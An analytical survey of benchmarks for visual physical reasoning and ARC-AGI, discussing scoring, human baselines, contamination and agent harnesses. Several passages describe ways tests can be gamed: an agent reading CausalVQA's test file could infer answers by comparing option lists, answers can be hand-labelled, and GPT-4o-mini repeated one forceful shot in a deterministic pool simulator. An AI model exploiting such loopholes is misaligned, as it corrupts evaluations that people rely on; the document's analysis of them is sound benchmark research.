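| MVPBench | Right answers for both videos | 25% | 92.9% | 40.2% (open models) | No |
| IntPhys 2, held-out | Right verdict on one video | 50% | 92.4% | 56.4% (V-JEPA 2) | Yes |
| CausalVQA | Right answers to both versions | 4% | 84.8% | 61.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Yes |

After correcting for guessing, a raw score of 50% would mean that a model can solve a third of the pairs on MVPBench, nothing on IntPhys 2, and about half of the questions on CausalVQA, so an average of the three scores would mean very little.

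The human score for CausalVQA isn't directly comparable with the model scores. Foss and colleagues never showed anyone both versions of a question, so the human score of 84.8% is the share of single answers that were right, while models get credit only for answering both versions correctly. The reported gap between people and Gemini is 23 points, but it falls to 13 when both are scored on single answers. If people had answered both versions, they would probably have scored between 74% and 85%, depending on how often they got both versions of the same question wrong. The lower figure assumes that their errors on the two versions are independent within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels.

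The MVPBench leaderboard uses a smaller "mini" version with a different mix of questions. Robot videos account for 47% of the full set but only 11% of the mini version, while the share of intuitive physics rises from 22% to 47%. Scores on the two versions should therefore not be compared. The size is also unclear, because Meta FAIR gives it as about 5,000 items but the released files contain about 18,400 questions, or 9,200 pairs.

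The first scores on these tests all come from models that are now well behind the best. Song and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5 beat every open model by more than 37 points on the 840 hard questions that remained after their attacks. They had used open Qwen models to screen out easier questions, which probably widened the gap. Even so, an open model's 40.2% on MVPBench in 2025 is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do today.

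### What private answers protect

For IntPhys 2 and CausalVQA, developers download the videos and questions, run their model, and upload its answers for scoring. Keeping the correct answers private prevents the most direct kind of contamination, in which a model is trained on the answers, and makes it harder to tune a model to the test. MVPBench has no such protection, and much of its source material had been public for years.

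The protection is only partial, because Meta receives a file of answers and can't verify that a particular model produced them. The 344 held-out videos of IntPhys 2 take about an hour to watch, so anyone could label them by hand.

CausalVQA has two further weaknesses. First, its clips are excerpts from longer recordings in EgoExo4D, a dataset that other developers can also obtain. A model trained on those recordings may have seen what happened after a clip ends, which is what anticipation questions are about. Second, the test file, as Foss and colleagues describe it, contains both lists of options for each question, and only the correct option has the same wording in both. An agent with access to the file could find the answer by comparing the lists, but a model that gets one version at a time can't.

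### Fail videos

A model that relies on what usually happens should do badly on events that turn out unusually. Chinchure and colleagues (2024), in *Black Swan*, built their benchmark, BlackSwanSuite, from 1,655 YouTube "fail" videos of accidents, pranks and other mishaps. In one of them, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and sends ornaments flying at a woman. The researchers divided each clip into the lead-up, the surprise and the aftermath, and wrote 15,469 questions for three tasks:

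- Forecaster shows the lead-up and asks what happens next.
- Detective shows the lead-up and the aftermath and asks what happened in between.
- Reporter shows the whole video and asks what happened.

Forecaster has only free-text answers. The other two tasks also come in a version with three options and a yes-or-no version.

| | Questions | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
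| Detective, three options | 2,415 | 33.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% | 90.0% |
| Detective, yes or no | 4,917 | 50% | 62.4% | 63.2% | 85.3% |
| Reporter, three options | 1,410 | 33.3% | 79.3% | 71.0% | 95.3% |
| Reporter, yes or no | 1,762 | 50% | 60.1% | 52.9% | 92.0% |

These models date from 2024. The human scores come from one expert who answered 150 questions of each type, so they have a margin of error of roughly three to six points and can't show how much people differ.

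The benchmark provides little evidence about foresight. On Forecaster, the only task that requires a prediction, human raters gave GPT-4o's answers 3.72 out of 5 for correctness and people's answers 3.38. People often don't see these accidents coming. Many continuations are plausible, and Chinchure and colleagues note that almost any relevant prediction earns credit. They also suspect that raters liked the models' more polished style.

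The fail-video test also gives weaker evidence than it seems to about whether models change their minds. Its yes-or-no questions ask whether a given explanation fits the video, and the explanations came from human annotators who had seen only part of it. Because the models hadn't made those guesses themselves, the answers don't show whether models stick to their own first impressions after seeing the whole video, as *Researchers used 1,600 YouTube fail videos to show AI models struggle* reported on the technology news site The Decoder. GPT-4o's score of 60.1% shows that it was bad at checking a statement against a video, which could have several causes.

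The yes-or-no format may be part of the problem. VideoChat2, an open model, scored 29.9% on the three-option Detective questions, partly because over a third of its responses contained no usable choice. It scored 63.0% on the yes-or-no version, close to the best model's score, but only 44.3% on Reporter. A strong bias toward one answer could produce this pattern if "yes" and "no" are not equally common as correct answers.

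Chinchure and colleagues also tried to separate perception from reasoning. On 150 Detective questions, the open model LLaVA-Video scored 58.6%. Its score rose to 65.0% with human descriptions of the lead-up and the aftermath, and to 68.6% when people added a comparison of the two. The Decoder interpreted this as a sign that the model fails before real reasoning starts. Perception clearly matters, but about two thirds of the gap between the model's original score and the expert's 90% remained even with the descriptions and comparison.

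### Is spotting the impossible the same as predicting?

Fail videos show surprising but possible events, whereas half of the IntPhys 2 videos show impossible ones. A perfect predictor could tell the two apart because it would give every continuation of a scene its correct probability, which is zero only for the impossible events.

Someone who can judge whether an event is possible can't always predict what will happen. A person can be certain that a ball won't pass through a wall but not know where it will bounce. They can reject an impossible event by noticing one broken rule, but to predict the bounce they also need the ball's speed and direction. In that respect, this kind of judgment should be easier than the predictions that Physion requires.

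Researchers who test V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, come close to treating the two as one ability. The model predicts part of a video from the rest, and they use the size of its error as a measure of surprise. On the original IntPhys, which has simpler scenes, a version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% this way, so good prediction was evidently enough for that test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to judge the videos in words, scored 56.4% despite its skill at describing videos.

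A large prediction error doesn't prove that an event is impossible. A busy scene is hard to predict even when nothing strange happens, and even a good predictor should make large errors on fail videos, where events are unexpected but possible. This is why Bordes and colleagues consider judging a single video harder than comparing two that differ only in the physics.

The same version of V-JEPA scored only 54.7% on the held-out videos of IntPhys 2. Bordes and colleagues suggest limited memory as one explanation. The predictive models typically process 16 to 32 frames at a time. If an object went behind a wall before those frames began, the model has no basis for predicting that the object will still be there later. It could therefore fail the test even if it had learned that objects persist.

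The form of the answer also affects what a test measures. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics* (2026) turns MVPBench's questions into judgments of whether a video is physically plausible. Video encoders can then be tested without a language model, by training a small classifier on the encoder's output. A high score shows that the output contains the necessary information, but a vision-language model built on the same encoder might still be unable to use it in an answer.

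A direct comparison would use the same clips for both tasks. Researchers could stop a video just before the ball reaches the wall and ask what the ball will do, then show a possible and an impossible ending and ask which is which. The model would have to score clearly above chance on both tasks. Otherwise, guessing would hide any link between the two abilities, as it may have done in Bagdonaviciute and Vineet's retest.

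## Where will the ball go? The Visual Physics Comprehension Test and its successors

The Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) tests prediction with still diagrams rather than video. Each diagram shows a ball at the top, several ramps below it and three buckets at the bottom, and the model has to say which bucket the ball will fall into. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. According to *VPCT*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the test has 100 diagrams, each with different ramps. Three volunteers each got all 100 right, so VPCT is much easier for people than Physion, on which people scored 71%.

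### One diagram, ramp by ramp

Suppose a diagram has the ball at the upper left, above three ramps. The top ramp slopes down to the right, so the ball rolls right and drops onto the middle ramp. The middle ramp slopes down to the left, so the ball bounces a little and rolls back to the left. A short bottom ramp sits below the left end of the middle ramp. If the ball leaves the middle ramp slowly, it lands on the bottom ramp and rolls into bucket 2, but if it leaves fast, it flies over the bottom ramp and into bucket 1.

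Most of this only requires seeing which way each line tilts, but the last step also depends on the ball's speed. The diagram doesn't give the speed, but for a ball that starts from rest it can be worked out from the geometry. If the ball rolls down a shallow ramp through a height d and then falls a height H, it leaves the ramp at v = √(10gd/7) and lands at a horizontal distance of about

x = v√(2H/g) = √(20dH/7) ≈ 1.7√(dH).

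Where the ball lands in the drawing doesn't depend on the strength of gravity or the drawing's scale. A ball that descends 1 cm on the ramp and then falls 4 cm lands about 3.4 cm past the end, and the same numbers hold in meters. The diagram doesn't show how bouncy the ball is, and the models' prompt only mentions "some elasticity". The volunteers' perfect scores suggest that the right bucket rarely depends on how bouncy the ball is.

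A still diagram also leaves out what a video shows through motion, such as an object's speed or its weight, which viewers of Physion++ had to infer from an earlier collision. But because VPCT uses still images, a model can't fail it by missing the decisive moment between sampled frames. This also means that a high score is no evidence that a model can follow a moving ball.

### From below 50% to 91%

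*Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) gives the earliest and latest VPCT scores. The GPT-5 figure comes from websites that collect benchmark results. The last two columns correct for guessing and apply the standard error formula to 100 items.

| Date | Model | Score | Share solved, corrected for guessing | 95% confidence interval for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Best at the time | Below 50% | Below 25% | |
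| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 66% | 49% | 57% to 75% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 91% | 86.5% | 85% to 97% |

The intervals for GPT-5 and Gemini don't overlap, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro Preview still led the public leaderboard in July 2026, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 seem to have no published VPCT score. Epoch AI copies its figures from the test's own web page, so they aren't an independent check. Some figures are averages over two or three runs, and others come from a single run.

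Gemini was still worse than the volunteers. It missed about nine diagrams that all three of them solved. If Gemini were as good as they are, all nine disagreements would favor the volunteers only about once in 500 times. But VPCT has little room left to rank models, because a model that scored 95% would be within the margin of error of Gemini's 91%.

*Visual prompt engineering for video models* presents the high scores as deceptive. Its researchers turned the buckets upside down and told the models to answer 0 if the ball wouldn't fall into any bucket. In the example they show, the model traced the ball's path along the ramps but then predicted that it would land in a bucket with no opening at the top. They conclude that these models are far from solving physics reasoning.

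The mistake is real, but it reveals little about the part of the task that VPCT was built to test. A model could trace the ball's path perfectly but never check the buckets, because they are always the right way up in ordinary diagrams. People in a hurry might make the same mistake. To find out, the researchers would need to test both models and people on a mix of ordinary and altered diagrams.

### Billiards with a longer and longer clock

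VPCT is a fixed set of diagrams, so it can't get harder as models improve. *BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new scenes, which can be made harder. It simulates a pool table seen from above, with a white cue ball and six others in random positions. The model gets one picture, in which an arrow shows the cue ball's direction and a number gives its speed, and must predict what happens in the next one, two, three, four or five seconds. There are 200 scenes for each length of time. The number of balls and the shape of the table never change, so time is the main way to adjust the difficulty.

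The model has to answer three questions:

- Collisions: which of the other balls will the cue ball hit?
- Walls: which of the four walls will the cue ball hit? Only the exact set counts, so random answers would be right about 6% of the time.
- Positions: where will each ball be when the time is up? An answer counts if it is within one ball radius of the true position.

The prompt gives a ball's speed under friction as v(s) = √(v₀² − 2μgs), where s is the distance traveled, μ is 0.002 and g is 9.8. The table is two units long, and friction slows a ball by less than 0.1 units per second over five seconds, so most of the difficulty is in the bounces.

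GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, at 73.6%, just ahead of GPT-5.4-Pro at 72.3%. It found the exact set of walls 90.3% of the time. The order of the top two is uncertain, because the overall scores don't quite follow from the stated weights. For Kimi-K2.5, for instance, the weights give 43.8% rather than the published 41.95%. Collisions and positions produced a stranger pattern:

| Model | Collisions, average over 1 to 5 seconds | Positions after 1 second |
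|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 78.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.7% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7% | 80.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 seem able to predict where the balls end up but not which ones collide. Wang and colleagues link this result to stasis bias, their term for a tendency to answer that nothing will happen when the outcome is hard to work out. They also take the result as a sign that predicting a final state and identifying the events behind it are separate abilities.

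A simpler explanation for the good position scores is that models can copy the starting positions from the picture. If the cue ball hits nothing, the other six balls stay where they are, so copying gets six of the seven balls right, or 86%. If the cue ball hits one ball and nothing else moves, copying still gets five of seven, or 71%. If each ball is scored separately, scores around 80% after one second require little more than reading coordinates off the axes.

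The low collision scores are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues chose the friction so that about half of the scenes contain a collision. A model that always answered "no collision" would be right about the other half, yet GPT-5.4 scored only 15.7%. Either the score depends mainly on the collisions that happened, in which case stasis bias would make it very low, or GPT-5.4 made some other mistake.

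GPT-5.4-Pro, which is the same base model as GPT-5.4 set to reason for longer, raised the collision score from 15.7% to 78.0% while using about eight times as many tokens. The 15.7% score therefore reflects the reasoning setting as much as the model's ability.

### When the model has to act

*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) combines six physics games and simulators to test whether a model can find an action that achieves a given goal. In PHYRE, the model places a ball so that a chain of collisions brings two objects into contact. In I-PHYRE, it removes blocks at the right moments, and in Kinetix it controls motors and thrusters. The other three are a pool simulator and the mobile games Angry Birds and Cut the Rope.

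Most of the pictures have labels or a grid, and the model chooses from simplified actions, such as one of 25 cells and one of five sizes for the ball in PHYRE. This prevents a model with a good plan from failing because its aim is imprecise. Even so, none of the 17 models, which are now outdated, solved more than about 4% of PHYRE's tasks on the first attempt, and the best reached 23.1% after ten. On I-PHYRE, OpenAI's o3 reached 81.7% in ten attempts.

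The pool results show that a success rate can mean little. GPT-4o-mini won every time, like the human player, and needed fewer attempts, but random play also succeeded 48% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that the model hit the ball as hard as it could along the straightest path to a pocket. The simulation had no randomness and the model nearly always gave the same answer, so a shot that happened to work kept working.

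The two mobile games are hard for people too. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* (2026), also in the table, gave models 28 levels of a puzzle game already tested on people, and as many attempts as people had.

| | Levels | Random actions | Best model using images | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 34 | 17.6% | 41.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 64.7% |
| Cut the Rope | 88 | 11.4% | 26.1% (Claude Opus 4) | 41.4% |
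| *Knowing Is Not Seeing* | 28 | | 32% | 61% within four attempts |

People did better in all three games, but none of them is easy in the way VPCT is. With so few levels, the gap between people and Claude in Angry Birds, 22 levels to 14, is only just large enough that it is unlikely to be luck.

These games measure how well a player learns from mistakes, as well as how well they predict. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2019) describes people playing a similar game, in which they drop a tool into a scene to get a red object into a green area. Some had a sudden insight, and others improved their aim a little with each failure, so a player with only a rough idea of where things will go can still win. In DeepPHY, models were bad at learning from their mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4, controlling a robot arm in Kinetix, described a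 sensible movement toward the target on its first attempt. It chose exactly the same action on the fifth attempt and had changed only one of six numbers by the twelfth.

A model can also fail because it clicks in the wrong place, even when its plan is good. In *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability*, Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026) had five models play The Incredible Machine 2, a 1990s game about complicated contraptions, with an ordinary mouse. None solved any of the six full puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini made reasonable plans but clicked in the wrong places, partly because they rounded their coordinates. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate computers, clicked accurately but planned badly. The models are small or old, and the study has no human baseline, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

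In *Knowing Is Not Seeing*, Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 of the 28 levels when it received the state of the game as text, more than the average person. The best result from images alone was nine. The study concludes that text, rather than vision, enables physical reasoning. But the exact positions in the text make it easier both to predict what an object will do and to put the tool in the right place. A test that only requires prediction can separate these two effects.

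### Chain reactions near a tipping point

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) runs such a test on much newer models. Each picture shows a side view of a chain reaction on a grid. A person pushes a ball, which sets off three to five mechanisms such as dominoes, pits, pendulums and seesaws, and the model has to say which bystanders will die. The simulator's 854 scenes form 427 minimal pairs. The two scenes in each pair differ slightly in one measurement, which determines whether a particular person survives.

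In one pair of scenes, a small ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, with spikes above a person called C. If the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes hit C. If it is 1.50 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move. Claude Opus 5.5 got both scenes wrong, predicting that C would survive the first and die in the second.

Ferrara also gave the models increasingly specific hints: a reminder to consider quantities, a pointer to the step that matters, and the calculation that decides the outcome, including the necessary numbers. The table compares results without hints and with the full calculation. The "deciding person" is the one whose fate differs between the two scenes in a pair, and "both scenes" means that the model got every person's fate right in both.

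| Model | Deciding person, unaided | With the calculation | Both scenes, unaided | With the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47% | 54% | 4% | 8% |
| Same answer for both scenes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

After correction for guessing, the two GPT-6 models solved about half of the deciding cases unaided. Four Claude models did much worse on the deciding person but were right about everyone else 85% to 90% of the time. In at least half of the pairs, they gave the same answers for both scenes. They seem to have predicted the rough course of the chain reaction without accounting for how a small change in one measurement would alter the result. They were also overconfident. In most scenes, they put the deciding person's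 chance of death at either at least 80% or at most 20%, but only about 60% of those predictions were right.

Replacing the picture with exact coordinates barely helped on DominoBench. On a subset of 124 scenes, three Claude models scored 57% to 59% on the deciding person from images and 60% to 64% from text. Coordinates helped Gemini more in *Knowing Is Not Seeing*, possibly because they helped mainly with placing objects. A DominoBench answer only lists who lives and who dies, so the model doesn't need to aim. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the studies also used different models and scenes.

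Ferrara concludes that the models fail at the quantitative step, because a hint pointing to the decisive mechanism helped most of them little, while one spelling out the calculation helped a lot. This is probably partly right, but the last hint also gives information that isn't in the picture, such as a ball's arrival speed measured in the simulation. A model could estimate some of these speeds from the geometry, as in the VPCT example. Other values, including the exact range of angles at which a notched ball rolls safely past someone's head, come from calibrating the simulator. So part of the improvement comes from information that even a perfect reasoner could only estimate.

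The GPT-6 models did best without help, but GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 overtook them once all the models had the calculation. It is unclear why, and the result doesn't fit the simple explanation that better models need less help.

### Does adjustable difficulty keep a test useful?

With a generator, a test's designer can draw new scenes if the answers to the old ones leak into training data, which isn't possible with VPCT's fixed set. A company can still train on scenes of the same type, and this is easy when the generator is public, as Ferrara's is. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's results with small models trained on CLEVRER show how much such training can raise a score.

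Making the scenes harder is riskier, because people will also find them harder. Suppose a person judges each ramp in a VPCT-style diagram correctly 98% of the time, a model does so 95% of the time, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong.

| Number of ramps | Person | Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| 30 | 55% | 21% | 33 |
| 100 | 13% | 1% | 13 |

The gap is largest at about 30 ramps, where the person is wrong almost half the time. A designer who sets the difficulty to maximize the gap would therefore get a test that people often fail. The test could still rank models, but not everyone could see the answers at a glance. Part of the low score would come from small errors adding up, which also happens to someone who understands ramps well.

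Prediction errors grow even faster in billiards. Pool balls are 57 mm across. If a player misjudges the cue ball's direction by 1 degree, it is about 9 mm off course after half a meter, which turns the path of the ball it hits by about 9 degrees. Half a meter later, that ball is 77 mm off course and misses the next one. Wang and colleagues write that most people can anticipate likely trajectories from a picture of a billiard table. That is plausible for the first collision, but few people could give the coordinates of seven balls after five seconds to within a ball's radius.

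DominoBench has a similar problem, because its scenes are deliberately close to a tipping point. People can easily see that a heavy block outweighs a small ball, but few could tell by eye whether a counterweight 1.25 or 1.50 squares wide will hold the seesaw up. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ferrara tested people, so we don't know how much of either benchmark people would find easy.

The remedy is to measure people's accuracy at each level of difficulty, not just for the whole test. In DominoBench, 89 pairs differ by one step on the grid, 208 by two and 130 by three, and the designer could change the generator to produce much larger differences. If people got nearly all the scenes right at a difference of ten steps and models didn't, DominoBench would have the kind of gap VPCT had in April 2025. The designer could then make the scenes harder as models improved, but only until people started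 to make mistakes.

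## Multi-step grid puzzles and games: three versions of ARC-AGI

When models catch up with one version of ARC-AGI, its designers release another and check that people can solve the new tasks. François Chollet introduced the original puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Mike Knoop founded, now runs the benchmarks and holds competitions. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

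All the tasks use grids of colored cells. Models usually receive the grids as numbers, so it is debatable whether ARC-AGI tests vision. But it has the same aim as VPCT. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles with more steps | Games without instructions |
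| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes, if successful |
| Early AI score | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 5% (Google model from June 2025) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best general-purpose model, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% or 81.2%, depending on the setup |

The human times and the early scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives the Google model's score. By mid-2026, Epoch AI's tables listed best scores of 99% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95% on ARC-AGI-2. The 81.2% figure for November comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and the other November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

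### A small puzzle

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver gets a few pairs of grids and has to find the rule that turns each input into its output. The solver then applies the rule to a new input. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colors. Here is a much smaller invented task, in which 0 is empty, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

```
Example 1              Example 2              New grid
1 0 0 0     0 0 0 0    0 1 0 0     0 0 0 0    1 0 1 1
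0 0 1 0     0 0 0 0    0 0 0 1     0 0 0 2    0 0 1 0
1 0 0 0  →  2 0 0 0    0 0 0 1  →  0 1 0 2    1 0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0 0     2 0 1 0    0 1 0 1     0 1 0 2    0 0 1 0
```

In both examples the blocks fall to the bottom, but some of them also turn red. In example 1 it is the pile on the left, and in example 2 the pile on the right, so position can't be what matters. Perhaps every pile of two or more turns red? No, because example 2 has a pile of two that stays blue. The rule that fits is that the tallest pile turns red. The new grid then takes two steps:

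```
Blocks fall      Tallest pile turns red
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0          0 0 2 0
1 0 1 0          1 0 2 0
1 0 1 1          1 0 2 1
```

ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but requires deeper reasoning. A task may require the solver to apply several rules in order, or to interpret a shape as a symbol, such as one that indicates what should happen to the other shapes.

### What people need to know, and how many succeed

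The designers limit the required knowledge to what psychologists call core knowledge, which they treat as innate rather than learned. For the games, this means knowing that objects persist and can collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games use no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or color conventions such as green for "go".

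The designers changed how they tested the tasks on people from version to version. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the average solving time for ARC-AGI-1, but not the number of testers or their success rate. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers had more than 400 untrained people try the tasks to ensure that people could solve every one.

For ARC-AGI-3, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They got no instructions and one attempt per game, though they could restart the level they were on. The organizers asked them to finish each game after 20 minutes and made them stop after 30. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level.

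The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that every game had at least two solvers, which is a much weaker claim than that a typical person can solve them all. Suppose only one person in five can solve a certain game. The chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is still

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%.

Many games had six or more solvers, so this is closer to the worst case than to the average. Some failures may also reflect impatience. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and people earned $5 for every game they solved, so they had a reason to drop a hard game for an easier one. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

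Still, the tasks now take people minutes instead of seconds. As with longer ramp puzzles, making them harder for models has made them harder for people too. Requiring that people can solve the tasks is a reasonable standard, but tasks that meet it aren't necessarily easy.

### How models caught up on the puzzles

The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by program search. The software had a library of hand-written operations and tried combinations until one reproduced the examples. The invented puzzle above needs only two operations, "drop the blocks" and "recolor the tallest pile". With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs, which a computer can quickly check, but 10 billion five-step programs. The longer chains in ARC-AGI-2 are therefore a serious obstacle to blind search.

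SOAR, which ARC Prize lists among the 2025 winners, guides its search with a language model that writes candidate programs and is then trained on its own search attempts. It reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) used no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. Combined with the 2025 competition winner, which had scored 24%, their program scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

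The breakthrough in 2024 was test-time training. A network normally stops learning before it is tested, but here it keeps adjusting its weights on the examples in the test puzzles, without seeing the answers. This raised the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5%. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a cheap version that trains a small network from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half, for 67 cents in total. This version got only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

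General-purpose language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The puzzles suit this approach because a model can test possible rules against the examples. If its first rule is only "blocks fall", it can apply that rule to example 1, find that the colors are wrong, and look for a better rule. ARC Prize (2025) calls this repeated improvement a refinement loop and presents it as the theme of that year's progress.

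Training data probably also helped. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number stood for which color, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches the ARC color code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it could have come from the puzzles that have been public for years, so it doesn't show that the private ones leaked. The foundation also suspects that models have trained on so many generated puzzles of this type that few private ones are new to them. If so, neither version tests adaptation to unfamiliar problems as well as it once did.

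A system that can afford more attempts or longer reasoning may solve more puzzles, so ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task. In its competitions, the foundation restricts computing power, and at one point it allowed $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Spending can't explain all of the progress, because the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, when Yi-Chia Chen won with a system that runs offline.

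### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game is a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colors. The player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, but nobody explains what these controls do or how to win. The model's prompt starts "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, s5i5, clicking on certain cells extends, shortens or rotates parts of a mechanism.

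Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The easy opening level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To rule out success by luck, the designers ran a million steps of random play on each game and required that random play never beat any level after the first.

What counts is how many actions a player needs, as well as whether they finish. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, its score for the level is

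S = min(1.15, h/a)².

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so people who gave up don't affect it. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The paper says a model can earn at most 115% for a level, although squaring 1.15 gives 132%. Either way, a model can't score more than 100% on a whole game.

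Later levels count for more: level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times, and so on. Suppose a model completes three levels of a five-level game and matches the human baseline on all of them except level 2, where it takes twice as many actions. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 4.5/15 = 30%.

The actual games have at least six levels. With six, level 1 is worth only 1/21 of the score, so a model that matched people on level 1 of every game and got no further would score 4.8%. Claude Opus 4.6's launch score of 0.5% could mean that it did this in about one game in ten, or that it finished the first two levels of nearly every game but took five times as many actions as people. The score alone doesn't show whether a model couldn't solve the early levels or solved them with too many actions.

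Testers also stop a model when it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because finishing at that point would earn only (1/5)² = 4% of the level's credit. But players must complete each level to reach the next, so a model that runs out of actions on level 2 of a six-level game also loses levels 3 to 6, which carry 86% of the weight. This could noticeably lower the score of a model that explores a lot early on but would play well later.

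*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking does not lower the score, so a model can compare thousands of plans between two moves. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts the action count as useful evidence about behavior but warns against defining good reasoning as human-like efficiency. A person and a model may need the same number of moves but learn different things about the game.

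### What the model remembers between moves

Scores stayed below 1% at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% in May 2026. By September a model had scored 99.9%, but part of the increase came from a change in the agent harness. This is the software that lets a model take many steps and determines what it remembers and which tools it can use.

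The foundation's standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after every move, so the model can carry forward only the notes in its visible reply. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this made its model GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was. OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and summarized older material when the conversation got long. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game called cd82, in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out such company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

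Since September the foundation has reported both kinds of score. It calls the setup with retained reasoning the provider adapter.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

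Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. On the standard harness, the score still rose greatly, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting.

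The right score depends on the question. The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, but the provider adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. The adapter is also closer to how developers would use the model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The designers found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models learned to finish the games. Because scores stop at 100%, the benchmark can't measure how far a model is ahead of the human baseline.

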